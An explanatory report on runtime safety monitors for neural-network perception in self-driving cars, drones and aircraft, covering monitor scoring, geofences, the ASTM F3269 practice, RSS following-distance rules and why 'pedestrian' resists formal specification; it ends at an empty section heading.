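# Defining unsafe perception for runtime safety monitors of machine-learned vision systems

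## What does a runtime safety monitor do around a learned vision system?

A runtime safety monitor is a component that watches a machine while it works and triggers a safe response when a safety condition fails. Engineers have used them in railway signalling, excavators and industrial robots, under names such as safety kernel, safety bag and guard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the simple example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its safety rule is easy to write down and check. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly, and stops the robot if the obstacle is too close.

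Self-driving cars, drones and some experimental landing aids for aircraft rely on cameras and neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Here the monitor has to help decide whether the network has found every pedestrian who matters, and no sensor measures that. Most of the research concerns road vehicles.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

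In a self-driving car, for example, software cleans up a frame from the front camera, such as by removing noise, and passes it to the detector. The detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to locate cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For each candidate object, it outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object in the image), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the detection is more likely to be right. The network often produces several boxes for the same object, so a further step deletes lower-scoring boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one.

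The software then discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold that engineers set in advance. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van scores 0.4. The software discards her box, which causes a missed detection, a real object that the vision system does not report. No threshold eliminates both missed detections and false detections, which are boxes with no real object behind them. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, for example, would keep the pedestrian's box but also let through more false detections.

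A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Engineers measure the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common requirement is at least 0.5. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7 for a system that locates runways during landing, because a badly placed box there would give the aircraft a wrong estimate of its own position. A box whose size is wrong enough to fail the requirement counts as both a false detection and a missed one.

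The boxes from one frame go to a tracker, which links them to boxes from earlier frames to estimate where each object is heading. This linking can fail even when the object is detected. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle more than five seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the tracker never established a trajectory for her.

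Tracked objects enter the world model, the system's internal record of what is around it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this record into a local model (the road layout, the other road users, the signals) and a domain model (how such things move, including braking, friction and human reaction times). The planner uses both to choose a manoeuvre, and a control layer turns the choice into steering and braking. If the pedestrian is missing from the local model, the planner can work correctly and still choose a path through the place where she is standing. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based detectors, calls this kind of failure silent because the planner gets no sign that anything is missing.

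The car's movement then changes what the camera records, so sensor, network and controller form a closed loop, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses them that way. A single bad frame may do no harm, since the tracker can carry an object across a short gap, but a longer gap matters a great deal. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) considers a perception module that handles ten frames a second and points out that the car keeps moving between the start of an error and its discovery. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so if a monitor needs five frames to raise an alarm, the car travels about 7 metres before the brakes are applied.

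Some vehicles use a different layout. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with newer systems in which the network passes the planner a compressed numerical representation instead of a list of objects with positions and speeds. The monitor then has no list to inspect, and writing a formal safety condition over the representation is still an open problem.

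### The checker and the recovery action

Usually, a primary system does the driving and a runtime monitor checks it. Here the primary system is the learned vision system and whatever acts on its output. When a check fails, a recovery action takes over, such as braking, slowing down or handing control to a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, as a learned controller, a monitor, a second controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between the two controllers. The learned controller does not have to be verified, but it stays in control only while the monitored conditions hold.

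The scheme depends on the recovery action as much as on the check, and for vision the recovery action is a weak point. A robot arm can fall back on a simple controller, but a car that needs its cameras to know where the road is has few such options, so designers tend to choose between handing over to a human driver and making an emergency stop. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing over is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. They also observe that most studies of monitors for machine learning end with the alarm and never examine what the vehicle should do next. The check is limited too, and in *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck for this family of designs.

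### Why not just test the network?

Engineers accept these difficulties because testing alone cannot establish the failure rates they need. Bloomfield and Rushby begin with aircraft, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is about even. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, which is some 115,000 years for one system or more than a century for a thousand copies running in parallel.

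The figures for cars are less extreme but still awkward. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a target of one death per billion miles means one death in roughly 33 million hours of driving. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand something far stricter.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but Waymo says the mileage is not yet large enough to give a statistically significant result for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance. Predicting future safety from past driving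 also assumes that the future system will resemble the past one, but this mileage combines many software releases.

Aircraft can still be certified because knowledge of the design fills the gap. An engineer who has examined how a system works, and is 95% confident that it contains no faults, can conclude much more from the same test, because *n* hours without failure now make another 10*n* likely. If the fleet accumulates 100,000 hours in its first year of service, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough, and each year of service then supports the next. Engineers call a component assured when they have enough evidence and argument of this kind to rely on it.

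We cannot yet examine a network with millions or billions of learned weights that way, but we may be able to examine a small checker. The checker also has an easier task, because it only has to test a condition in the situations that arise, rather than show that the network behaves safely in every possible situation. If the checker is assured and covers the dangerous failures, the argument that the whole system is safe can rest mostly on the checker. It is unclear whether a checker for vision can be both small and good enough to do this.

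### The missing ground truth

The factory robot's monitor works because a laser reading can be compared directly with the rule. Ferreira and colleagues try the same approach on a car's emergency braking system and find that it fails. A simple laser signal shows that something is ahead but not whether it is a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, or a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly may be enough. Stopping for everything would make the car nearly unusable. A camera image contains the missing information, but no simple rule about pixel values can extract it, which is why the system needs a network.

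So the monitor has no ground truth, meaning a record of what is really in the scene, to compare with the network's answer. Engineers have ground truth during development because people have drawn the correct boxes on recorded images. Those boxes don't exist on the road, and a component that could locate every pedestrian reliably would make the detector unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues identify this lack of ground truth as the main difference from ordinary runtime checking, where the measured state of the system serves as ground truth. They conclude that a monitor cannot detect perception errors directly.

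The monitor must therefore rely on indirect evidence, which it can look for in three places. The first is the input image, which may be too dark, too blurred or unlike the training images. Checking the input does not depend on the network, so this kind of check is easier to build, but it cannot show whether this particular network copes well with fog. The second is the network's internal state, the values it computes on the way to its answer, which the monitor can compare with values recorded on familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues report that results from this approach vary widely and that researchers have not agreed on which layer of a network to monitor.

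The third place a monitor can check is the network's output. An object that keeps appearing and disappearing from frame to frame suggests an error. A low confidence score might too, but these scores are unreliable. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as some digit with a probability above 0.95. A missed object has no bounding box and therefore no score at all. Some monitors also use data from outside the network, such as from a laser scanner or a second camera.

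### Scoring a monitor

Since every one of these signals is indirect, a monitor will miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that many later studies use. Let *S* be a score for how safe the events following a frame turn out to be, and *M* a score for how well the vehicle carries out its task. Then, averaged over all frames:

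- safety gain = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it
- residual hazard = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor
- availability cost = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it

Adding the first two lines cancels their shared term and leaves the total hazard of the unmonitored system. A monitor can move hazard from "remaining" to "prevented", and the third line measures what the system loses in doing so.

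The simplest version counts each frame as either right or wrong, so the scores are counts of frames. Dario and colleagues applied this version to their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images, with three monitors in a row. One checked that the aircraft was inside its normal approach path, another checked image properties such as brightness, and another checked the network's internal values. The table scales their result to 1,000 frames. The last two rows are simple calculations for comparison.

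| Monitor | Wrong frames caught (safety gain) | Wrong frames missed (residual hazard) | Right frames rejected (availability cost) | Right frames used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 798 |
| All three monitors | 97 | 105 | 311 | 487 |
| Random alarms at the same rate | 82 | 120 | 326 | 472 |
| Alarm on every frame | 202 | 0 | 798 | 0 |

The three monitors together catch nearly half of the wrong frames. Per 1,000 frames, they raise 408 alarms and catch 97 wrong frames, while the same number of random alarms would catch 82. The monitor of internal values does better relative to chance when used alone. It catches 40 wrong frames with 106 alarms, compared with about 21 for random alarms. Dario and colleagues judge the availability of the monitored systems too low for safety-critical use.

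The bottom row shows why a safety gain should always be quoted with an availability cost. A monitor that always raises the alarm leaves no residual hazard, but it also keeps the vehicle from moving. For example, when Dario and colleagues blurred the test images to a medium degree, the monitor of image properties rejected all of them, including the 58% on which the detector was still right. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a neural-network monitor had an availability cost of 0.77 and a safety gain below 0.005. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the problem to exclude "always brake and stop" by requiring that the correction interfere as little as possible, but acknowledges that interference is itself hard to measure.

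Even the "perfectly safe" claim holds only if the recovery action is safe. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone choosing an emergency landing site. Rejecting a good site may leave only bad ones, so a false alarm reduces safety and the safety gain can be negative.

Frame-by-frame scoring can also make a monitor look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, noise or another disturbance degrades the camera image. The monitor's frame-level scores looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But when measured by what happened to the car and the pedestrian, it prevented half of the accidents and cut availability by 80%. Much of the gap comes from the recovery action. The car stopped at the first alarm and stayed stopped, so a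 false alarm early in a run ended the driving for the rest of that run.

The two sets of scores differ because not every wrong frame is dangerous. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may have no consequences, but if the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path for one second, the pedestrian may die. The designer of a monitor for a learned vision system therefore has to decide what counts as unsafe perception and how complex the checker must be to recognise it. The designer also has to decide what a component can check besides the vehicle's own actions, such as leaving a permitted area, while staying simple enough to be assured. Some engineers doubt that the checker can be much simpler than the network it checks.

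## Which safety properties can a monitor check simply?

A monitor can check a safety property simply when it only has to compare a measured number with a limit. For example, it can check that an unmanned aircraft stays inside its permitted airspace or that a vehicle stays below a set speed. Checking that a self-driving car keeps a safe distance from the car in front also takes only a little arithmetic, but the measurements of the other car come from the self-driving car's perception system.

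### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a map that an aircraft must stay inside or keep out of. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study of an aircraft with a neural network at the controls, lists three common ways to draw one: a polygon with coordinates for each corner, a rectangle of maximum and minimum latitude and longitude, or a point and a distance. The monitor measures the aircraft's position, usually by satellite navigation, and uses geometry to check it against the boundary. For example, the monitor in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) computes the distance to each side of the polygon and estimates how soon the aircraft will cross the boundary. That aircraft's flight permit required a runtime check of its position.

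The monitor must raise the alarm before the aircraft reaches the fence, and how early depends on the recovery action. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes a drone whose last resort is to cut power to its motors. The paper defines a "critical volume" as the largest region in which a drone that loses power still comes down inside the fence, and the safety system cuts the power as soon as the drone leaves that region. Leaving a smaller cone around the planned flight path triggers a milder response, in which the drone abandons its task and returns to the start of the path.

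Position errors and delays use up some of the margin, but engineers can measure both. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports a position error below 2 metres and a delay of about 1.03 seconds before enforcement in its tests. At 50 metres a second, the fastest speed in the accompanying simulations, an aircraft would travel about 52 metres during that delay. The simulated warning zone was 1 kilometre deep, so the error and delay together would use about 5% of it. The recovery action, which enforces the fence by jamming the drone's radio link from the ground, was the weaker part. In hardware tests within 50 metres, it disconnected the drone with 95% accuracy.

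A geofence monitor can still fail. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists satellite navigation faults, bad weather, broken actuators and badly drawn fences as possible causes of an incursion. Engineers can analyse most of these with ordinary methods and respond by, for example, adding a second receiver or widening the margin for wind. A geofence also covers only one hazard, since a drone can hit a crane while staying inside its fence.

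### The ASTM practice for aircraft

ASTM, an international standards organisation, has generalised this design in its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only flight behaviour. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is broader, though still intended mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance process, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

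The practice distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The bounds are the limits of safe behaviour, and crossing them means that the whole protective scheme has failed. The threshold lies inside the bounds and is the point at which the monitor switches control to a recovery function. For the drone that cuts its own power, the fence is the bound and the edge of the critical volume is the threshold.

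ASTM also restricts which data the monitor may use. Data without assurance must first pass through an "input manager", which compares independently measured variables using a known model of how they should behave. For example, if the satellite receiver shows an aircraft moving 200 metres in one second while the airspeed sensor shows 20 metres a second, at least one is probably wrong.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard, which they helped to draft. At every point in the aircraft's intended range of operation, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid operation at that point. Both also need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own.

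One example is a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center. If the drone crosses its geofence, the safety system ends the flight. This recovery action would be dangerous over a city, but it is acceptable here because the drone's route crosses unpopulated land and the geofence keeps it there.

### Speed limits

*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) lists speed, altitude and location among the operating limits that a monitor can check on an unmanned aircraft. The speed check also works on a road vehicle, where wheel sensors measure the speed and the recovery action is to cut the power or brake.

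The threshold again has to allow for the monitor's response time. Suppose a car must never exceed 50 km/h, it can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the monitor takes half a second to act. The car could gain 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) in that time. If the speed measurement can also be wrong by 1 km/h, the monitor has to act at about 43.6 km/h.

This works if the limit is fixed, but a safe speed often depends on the conditions. In a set of model safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use maximum speed as an example of behaviour that is hard to bound, because the limit may need to be lower in bad weather. Comparing the speed with the limit is still as easy, but the limit now depends on conditions that the wheel sensors do not measure.

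The same problem arises if the car reads the limit from road signs with a neural network. If the network reads a 30 as an 80, the monitor will accept any speed below 80. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar circularity in designs that adjust safety margins to the driving situation, because recognising the situation is, in general, the perception problem itself. A designer can avoid this circularity by taking the limit from a map or by setting one low limit for all conditions, though a single low limit means slower driving on clear days.

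### A safe following distance

How far behind another car is far enough? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules that they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its aim is that a self-driving car should never cause an accident. A promise never to be in one would be impossible to keep, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from hitting it. In Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the minimum distance behind a car travelling in the same direction is, with simpler symbols than the original:

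*d* = max(0, *v* × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v* + *a* × *ρ*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) − *u*² ÷ (2 × *B*))

- *d* is the minimum safe gap between the front of the following car and the back of the lead car
- *v* is the speed of the following car
- *u* is the speed of the lead car
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the response time of the following car
- *a* is the most that the following car may accelerate during the response time
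- *b* is the least that the following car will brake afterwards
- *B* is the most that the lead car is assumed to brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as *B* while the following car is still accelerating, and the following car then brakes only as hard as *b*. The first two terms give the distance that the following car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the lead car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

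Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds. It accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² during that time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the following car covers about 10.4 metres during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5² ÷ 8, or about 57.8 metres, to stop, while the lead car needs 20² ÷ 16, or 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

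The monitor compares the actual gap with this distance. If the gap is too small, the recovery action is to brake at a rate of at least *b* once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will not hit the car in front, because the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and when it first becomes unsafe there is still just enough room for the response to work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the same result for motion along a lane. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement.

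The rule also stays manageable in heavy traffic, because the car can check each of the other vehicles separately and then apply the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration.

Both proofs depend on the assumed values being right. If the lead car brakes harder than *B*, the cars may collide. Setting *B* extremely high would reduce this risk, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still and could not keep up with normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. The table shows how much the answer changes when one input changes and the rest stay as in the example.

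| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 63 m |
| Following car may brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Lead car could stop instantly | 68 m |
| World model gives the lead car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 | 38 m |
| World model does not contain the lead car | No minimum |

### The same check without the lead car

The last two rows of the table concern errors in perception. Overestimating the lead car's speed by 10% makes the required gap about 5 metres too short, which a generous margin could cover. No margin helps if perception misses the lead car, because the formula has no gap to test and no speed to use for *u*.

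Suppose the real gap is 30 metres and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. If the lead car is in the world model, the check fails because the gap is less than 43 metres, and the following car has to brake. If the detector misses the lead car, the same software finds nothing ahead and allows the following car to keep its speed or accelerate. The lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 2.5 seconds, having covered 25 metres. The following car, still at 20 m/s (72 km/h), covers the 55 metres to the stopped car in 2.75 seconds and hits it. The monitor raises no alarm, even though its code has no mistakes and the theorem behind it is true.

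The opposite error is a false detection. If the world model contains a car 10 metres ahead that doesn't exist, the same monitor would brake hard on an empty road.

RSS does have rules for road users that the car cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van. The rules let the car assume that hidden road users move no faster than some reasonable speed, and require it to drive slowly enough to be safe if they appear. But these rules cover an object only until it comes into view, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define as the moment when nothing blocks the line between it and the car. After that, the ordinary rules apply, and they assume that the object is in the world model. Neither set of rules protects a pedestrian who is in plain view but whom the detector has missed.

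Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem. They propose testing it on recorded data and having at least two independent subsystems detect each object, and they estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. If two subsystems each failed in one hour out of every 32,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody can feasibly confirm independence to that standard, because some scenes are difficult for any perception system.

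### Who measures the variables?

A property is simple to check if the monitor can measure the relevant variables itself, through a channel that engineers have good reason to trust, and if a safe response is still possible when the alarm comes. A geofence monitor, for example, can measure the aircraft's position itself. Following distance is harder to check, although its formula is hardly more complicated than the geometry of a geofence, because the monitor usually takes the gap and the other car's speed from the system it is supposed to check.

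This can work even when the primary system uses a camera. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which an aircraft steers along a runway or taxiway using a neural network's estimate of its distance from the centre line. The monitors estimate the same distance in three other ways: from satellite velocity measurements, conventional image processing that detects the painted line, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration. If the aircraft seems likely to leave the paved surface, the system commands it to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

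To test the monitor, the engineers deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They could build such a monitor because runways do not move. Software can use a runway database and a reliable reading of the aircraft's position to calculate its distance from the centre line, without recognising anything in an image. A monitor cannot locate pedestrians this way, because no database contains the current position of every pedestrian.

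Bloomfield and Rushby use this difference to divide systems into two classes. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard (their word for a monitor) is assured and uses no AI or machine learning for perception or for choosing actions. A drone with a geofence can belong to this class, as can many robots that work inside a "virtual cage". In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on AI or machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car whose following-distance monitor uses the main world model belongs to this second class, even if engineers have carefully verified the monitor's own code.

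Checking actions is much easier than checking perception. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the guard as, in effect, simulating a proposed action against the world model and checking whether the result is safe. Conventional software can do this well because engineers understand braking, friction and the rules of the road. But the simulation only shows that the action is safe in the world as the model describes it. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and of REDriver, a system that checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law.

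Such guards are still useful because they can stop the planner from pulling out in front of a car that is in the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby see a guard on actions as a way to reduce how often the car has to fall back on a cruder backup, such as an emergency brake with its own radar. The argument that the whole system is safe then has to rest on that backup, or on some other reason to trust the world model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that perception without AI is difficult and that the guard may therefore need AI too.

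### Changing the job to suit the monitor

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the vehicle has to do. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. If the bus shares the road with cars and pedestrians, it needs a sophisticated perception system, and so does any monitor that checks whether the bus has seen them. On a dedicated track isolated from other traffic, neither the bus nor its monitor needs one. The monitor could then check the bus's position and speed much as a railway system does, with braking as a safe response.

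The physical barrier around the track now provides much of the protection that the pedestrian detector would have provided, so engineers have to assure the barrier instead, including its gates and crossings. The bus also becomes less useful because it can only go where there is a track. Similarly, keeping the German cargo drone away from towns makes ending the flight an acceptable recovery action but limits where the drone can deliver.

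Bloomfield and colleagues offer a test of whether a monitor is feasible. There must be a region of operation that is both safe and effective, and engineers must be able to describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the machine-learning component. The monitor must be able to detect when the system leaves that region, and a recovery function must be able to act on the alarm.

A geofence passes this test because the permitted airspace is large enough to be useful, a list of coordinates describes it, and the aircraft can turn back or land. A fixed speed limit passes if it is high enough for the vehicle to be useful. The following-distance rule passes if the monitor has trustworthy measurements of the gap and the other car's speed, but not if both come from an unassured detector.

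A car would be safer, and could still drive normally, if its perception always met a condition such as "the world model contains every pedestrian who could enter the car's path in the next three seconds". But this condition is hard to define in a form that a monitor can check. Replacing "pedestrian" with "anything that reflects a laser" makes the condition measurable, but the car would then stop for everything, which Ferreira and colleagues found made it nearly unusable. Limiting the car to walking pace would be easy to check and would prevent many deaths, but few people would want to travel in it. To keep the original condition, engineers would have to define "pedestrian" for the monitor in simpler terms than the network uses.

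## Why is there no complete definition of a pedestrian?

Engineers can list features that most pedestrians have, but they have no list that covers every pedestrian, excludes everything else and can be checked in an image. This is a problem because ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, is based on the assumption that engineers have completely specified what each component must do and can check the finished component against that specification.

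*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) found that only about half of the checking methods in the standard, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, still apply to a component without a specification. Even that figure holds only if engineers can understand how the component works, which they generally cannot do with a neural network.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

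A complete specification gives the one correct output for every permitted input. To write one for a component that only has to decide whether an image shows a pedestrian, engineers would need a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. A condition is sufficient if only pedestrians meet it and necessary if every pedestrian meets it.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest that an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing up. This sufficient condition leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden behind something. It isn't perfectly sufficient either, since a shop mannequin also meets it. Engineers could add "or sitting in a wheelchair" and "or partly hidden", but they would then have to account for someone kneeling to tie a shoe or carrying a mattress across the road.

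One proposed necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. Almost every pedestrian meets it, but so do dogs, litter bins and most parked cars.

A monitor could use necessary and sufficient conditions to catch different errors. If the detector reports a pedestrian who is 3 metres tall, the report violates a necessary condition, the height limit, and the monitor can flag a probable false detection. To catch a missed detection, the monitor has to find something in the image that meets a sufficient condition but that the detector has not reported. The height limit can't be used for this, because an object can be within the limit without being a pedestrian.

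Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the height rule as a fallback. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car could treat the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. They accept that applying the rule to every object would be unrealistic. The fallback also cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed entirely.

### The grounding problem

The sufficient condition looks easy to write as a formula: the image contains a torso, a head, two different legs and two different arms, and they are connected. Software can easily process a statement like this, but a camera image is only a grid of pixel values, so the software would first have to identify the body parts from those values.

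The formula defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", but these words have no complete definition in terms of pixels either. A leg, for example, may be bent, hidden under a long coat or directly behind the other leg. Defining it as a thigh, a knee, a calf and a foot means that each of those needs a definition too. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

One proposal is to use a description that is closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of a body whose parts can move relative to one another. Software can fit this model to the pixels, and a person can inspect it to see which shapes it allows. But engineers still need example images for part of the model's training.

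A dictionary definition of "pedestrian" does not give a computer anything to measure. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, starts with Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". That excludes wheelchair users, so the paper replaces "pedestrian" with "person". This is closer to what the engineers mean, but it is ambiguous, and the dictionary entry for "person" only leads to "human", which a computer cannot measure either.

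Delseny and colleagues point out that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It usually does little harm when the reader is a programmer, who already knows what a person is. It matters more for machine learning because the system receives only pixels, which are a long way from the concept in the requirement.

### When the dataset becomes the specification

Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training images have to supply what the definition lacks. Sometimes examples are the only way to state what a component should do, so they argue that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. In practice, a pedestrian is then whatever people have labelled as one in those images.

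Salay and Czarnecki are more sceptical and write that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A written condition can cover an unlimited number of inputs, while a dataset is finite and may not represent the road well. Dangerous situations are often rare in it, and the world can change after the data is collected. They propose writing the strongest possible partial specification, a set of conditions that determines the correct output for some inputs and leaves the others open, and adding written requirements for the dataset. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since both proposals require engineers to examine the data as carefully as they would a written requirement.

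In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues wrote requirements for a detector that would work at British crossings and compared them with JAAD, a public dataset of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. They found no people with disabilities, no one running, no fog and no umbrellas in the dataset, and noted gaps in the range of skin colours and ethnicities. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car would have to decide whether to stop.

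Using this dataset as the specification would leave out wheelchair users, runners and everyone in fog. Ordinary testing on images from the same recordings would not reveal the gap, because a network could get a perfect score even if it missed every wheelchair user on the road.

Labellers must also decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a cyclist or both. A similar case confused the software in the Uber crash. Gauerhof and colleagues require each labelled box to contain the whole person and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. They could not establish whether JAAD's boxes meet this requirement, because its creators published little about how they checked the labels.

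### What engineers write instead

One useful kind of partial specification is an invariance, a change to the input that must not change the output. If a network recognises a pedestrian on the left of an image, it should still recognise her when she appears further to the right. Salay and Czarnecki write this as:

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

Here *I* is the image, *F* is the network and *g* is the change, such as moving the person, adding snow or dimming the light. The requirement differs slightly for a network that also draws bounding boxes, because the box should move with the person.

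Engineers can test an invariance without knowing the right answer for either image. They can also use it to make new training data, for example by adding artificial snow to labelled images and keeping the labels. But an invariance only requires the answers to agree, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every invariance.

Invariances also have limits. With enough snow, nobody could see the pedestrian, and a figure moved from the pavement into a shop window is probably a mannequin. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding conditions about the surroundings, such as a maximum distance from the road, but the monitor then has to recognise the road and the shop window too.

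Engineers can use human performance to decide how much snow is too much. People recognise pedestrians very well even though they cannot define them, and Salay and Czarnecki call all humans experts on the subject. Suppose engineers show volunteers the same street scenes with more and more snow added, and the volunteers' answers start to change once snow covers 30% of the image. The engineers could then require that the network's answers not change below 30%.

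Measuring how much snow people can tolerate in an image gives engineers a limit they can justify, but the limit depends on the experiment. Volunteers who can study an image for ten seconds will tolerate more snow than drivers who have half a second. People also overlook pedestrians in the dark, so matching human performance may be too low a standard. A monitor on the road can't test volunteers on each new image, so it can only compare the amount of snow in the image with the limit.

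Another approach is to limit the requirement to one scenario. Gauerhof and colleagues begin with a rule for the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements for the detector:

- when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians who are on it or within a metre of it
- it must not miss any of them in more than one frame out of five
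- it must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position

The numbers in the requirement depend on how the rest of the car works. The next component ignores changes that last for a single frame, so an occasional miss is tolerable. The 50 metres is meant to be the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, slowing by about 20 km/h each second. But braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, which leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for the car to decide.

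The scenario replaces "every pedestrian" with a much smaller group, and engineers can measure distances, frames and centimetres. It also relies on the assumption that people cross only at the crossing. The requirement still contains the word "pedestrian", so engineers still need labelled images to test it.

### The SMIRK safety case

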